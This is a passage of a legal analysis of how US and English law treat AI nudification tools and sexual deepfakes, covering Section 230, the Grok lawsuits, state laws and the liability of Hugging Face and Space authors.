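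The Congressional Research Service found in 2023 that no court had yet decided how Section 230 applied to recent generative AI products. Lawsuits over Grok may provide an answer. Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok turned their photos into CSAM. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (2026) suggests the case could test the law's limits. Four other people have brought a proposed class action in San José, which xAI wants to move to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A ruling against xAI would only partly help someone suing Hugging Face, because the two companies differ.

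Some plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content, with mixed results in court. Losing the Section 230 defence would not by itself make Hugging Face liable, and the same is true of the DSA's protection for hosts.

#### Federal criminal law

Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges. Its exceptions specifically list the federal laws on the sexual exploitation of children and the part of the Communications Act that now contains the Take It Down offence.

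Under those laws, liability is very different when the person in the photo is a child. They cover an image altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct, and a user can commit a crime by making or keeping one, even without sharing it. Nudity alone does not always meet the definition of such conduct, which includes a "lascivious" display of the genitals.

A Space's author or host would generally need to know about the material to be guilty. US federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they become aware of it, but not to search for it.

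### State laws against nudification tools

Several states have tried to hold the companies that supply the tools liable. Section 230 is an added obstacle for these states because it overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones.

Minnesota enacted a ban on nudification apps on 7 May 2026. State officials can fine technology companies that enable users to create AI nude images of real people, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) explains. The bill legislators introduced in 2025 applied to anyone who owned or controlled a website or program and let users undress people in images with it. It did not explicitly require the owner to know about a particular image. Under wording like that, both a Space's author and Hugging Face could be liable, since each controls part of the service.

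xAI challenged the law days before it was due to take effect, and Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it while the case continues. He noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images. According to Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he also held the company's delay of almost three months against it. This was not a final ruling on whether the law is valid.

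The law may be vulnerable to a legal challenge. *nudification*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Moody, includes the criticism that the law does not require the image to be non-consensual and that its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. A law that covers an adult's edit of their own photo restricts more speech than is needed to protect other people. But software cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so a law that depended on consent would be harder for a general-purpose image editor to follow and for the state to enforce.

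California's law depends more on what the defendant knew. Since January 2026, it has let victims sue people who knowingly facilitate sexual deepfakes or recklessly help others to make or share them. A company that supplies services to a deepfake pornography business can be presumed to have broken the law if it keeps doing so for more than 30 days after receiving sufficient evidence. This rule fits a Space that advertises undressing far better than it fits a general editor. As under the DSA, reporting either kind with proof would strengthen a victim's case.

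Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok on 23 November 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law, the Associated Press reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public about their safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. A claim based on a company's own statements has a better chance of avoiding Section 230, because the company provided them itself.

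The same approach would be harder to use against Hugging Face. The company prohibits sexual content made without consent, but that rule for users does not amount to a promise that every Space has a filter. A state would have to identify a more specific statement that was false, or argue that lending hardware to unfiltered editors was itself unfair.

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims another route by letting them sue in federal court over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The Senate has passed it, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an article by YAC News, an openly partisan outlet.

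### Offences in England and Wales

When Transformer wrote about celebrity deepfake models on Hugging Face in July 2025, sharing non-consensual sexual imagery was already illegal in the UK. Parliament had also just passed a law against making it. The new offence, in section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, has applied in England and Wales since 6 February 2026. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal law.

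Under section 66E, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that adult's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film and appear to show the adult in an intimate state. The prosecution does not have to prove a sexual motive or an intention to cause distress, but a reasonable excuse is a defence.

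A person is in an intimate state if their genitals, buttocks or breasts are exposed, or if they are wearing only underwear. The offence is therefore wider than the EU's ban. It is less clear whether a bikini counts, because people wear bikinis in public.

Section 66F makes it a separate offence to ask for such an image, whether or not anyone makes it. Parliament evidently had in mind people who ask others online to produce deepfakes. Whether typing an instruction into software counts as a request is less clear. This would matter to someone whose attempt failed, such as a user of the Spaces AI Forensics monitored. If the editor works, the user has probably created the image, and section 66E applies.

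#### People who supply the tools

Section 66E does not fit the Space's author well, because the author has not intentionally made an image of the particular woman. Another possible charge is encouraging or assisting a crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which can apply to someone who supplies help believing that another person will use it to commit an offence. An author who reads complaints about nudification and leaves the Space unchanged would be at greater risk than one who does not know how visitors use it. Even then, the author could argue that it was reasonable to offer a tool with many lawful uses.

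The government has also proposed to punish suppliers directly. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that she would use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban companies from supplying tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. That description covers a dedicated undressing app, but the ban would cover a general image editor only if the final wording extends to tools that can foreseeably make such images. Ministers often bring offences into force some time after a bill becomes law, so a supplier's liability also depends on when it supplied the tool.

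The same bill contained an offence for tools that make CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covered making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, including software and electronic files. A LoRA trained for that purpose would qualify even if nobody had used it, but an editor built to change ordinary photos would not qualify merely because it can also produce illegal images. Making a realistic indecent image of a child has long been a crime under the Protection of Children Act 1978, whatever tool the person uses.

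Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires services where users can see each other's content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. The Act probably covers Hugging Face because of its public repositories, provided the company has enough of a connection to the UK. But these duties mainly concern material from one user that other users can encounter, so they may not cover an image returned only to the person who requested it.

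### One image that nobody shares

The table assumes that a user uploads a photo of a real adult to an unfiltered, general-purpose Space, asks it to undress her without her consent, and privately receives a realistic nude image. The Space does not advertise undressing, a third party wrote it, and neither the author nor Hugging Face knows about this particular request.

| | United States | England and Wales |
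|---|---|---|
| User | No Take It Down offence unless the user publishes the image or threatens to; state law may differ | Very probably guilty of creating an intimate image without consent |
| Space's author | No clear federal offence; possible fine in Minnesota; liability in California depends largely on knowledge; uncertain protection under Section 230 | No clear offence from supplying a general editor; possible liability for assisting if the author believes users will commit the offence |
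| Hugging Face as host | No image on the platform to remove; possible exposure under Minnesota law; better Section 230 defence than the author | Criminal liability unlikely without knowledge; Online Safety Act duties fit a private result poorly |
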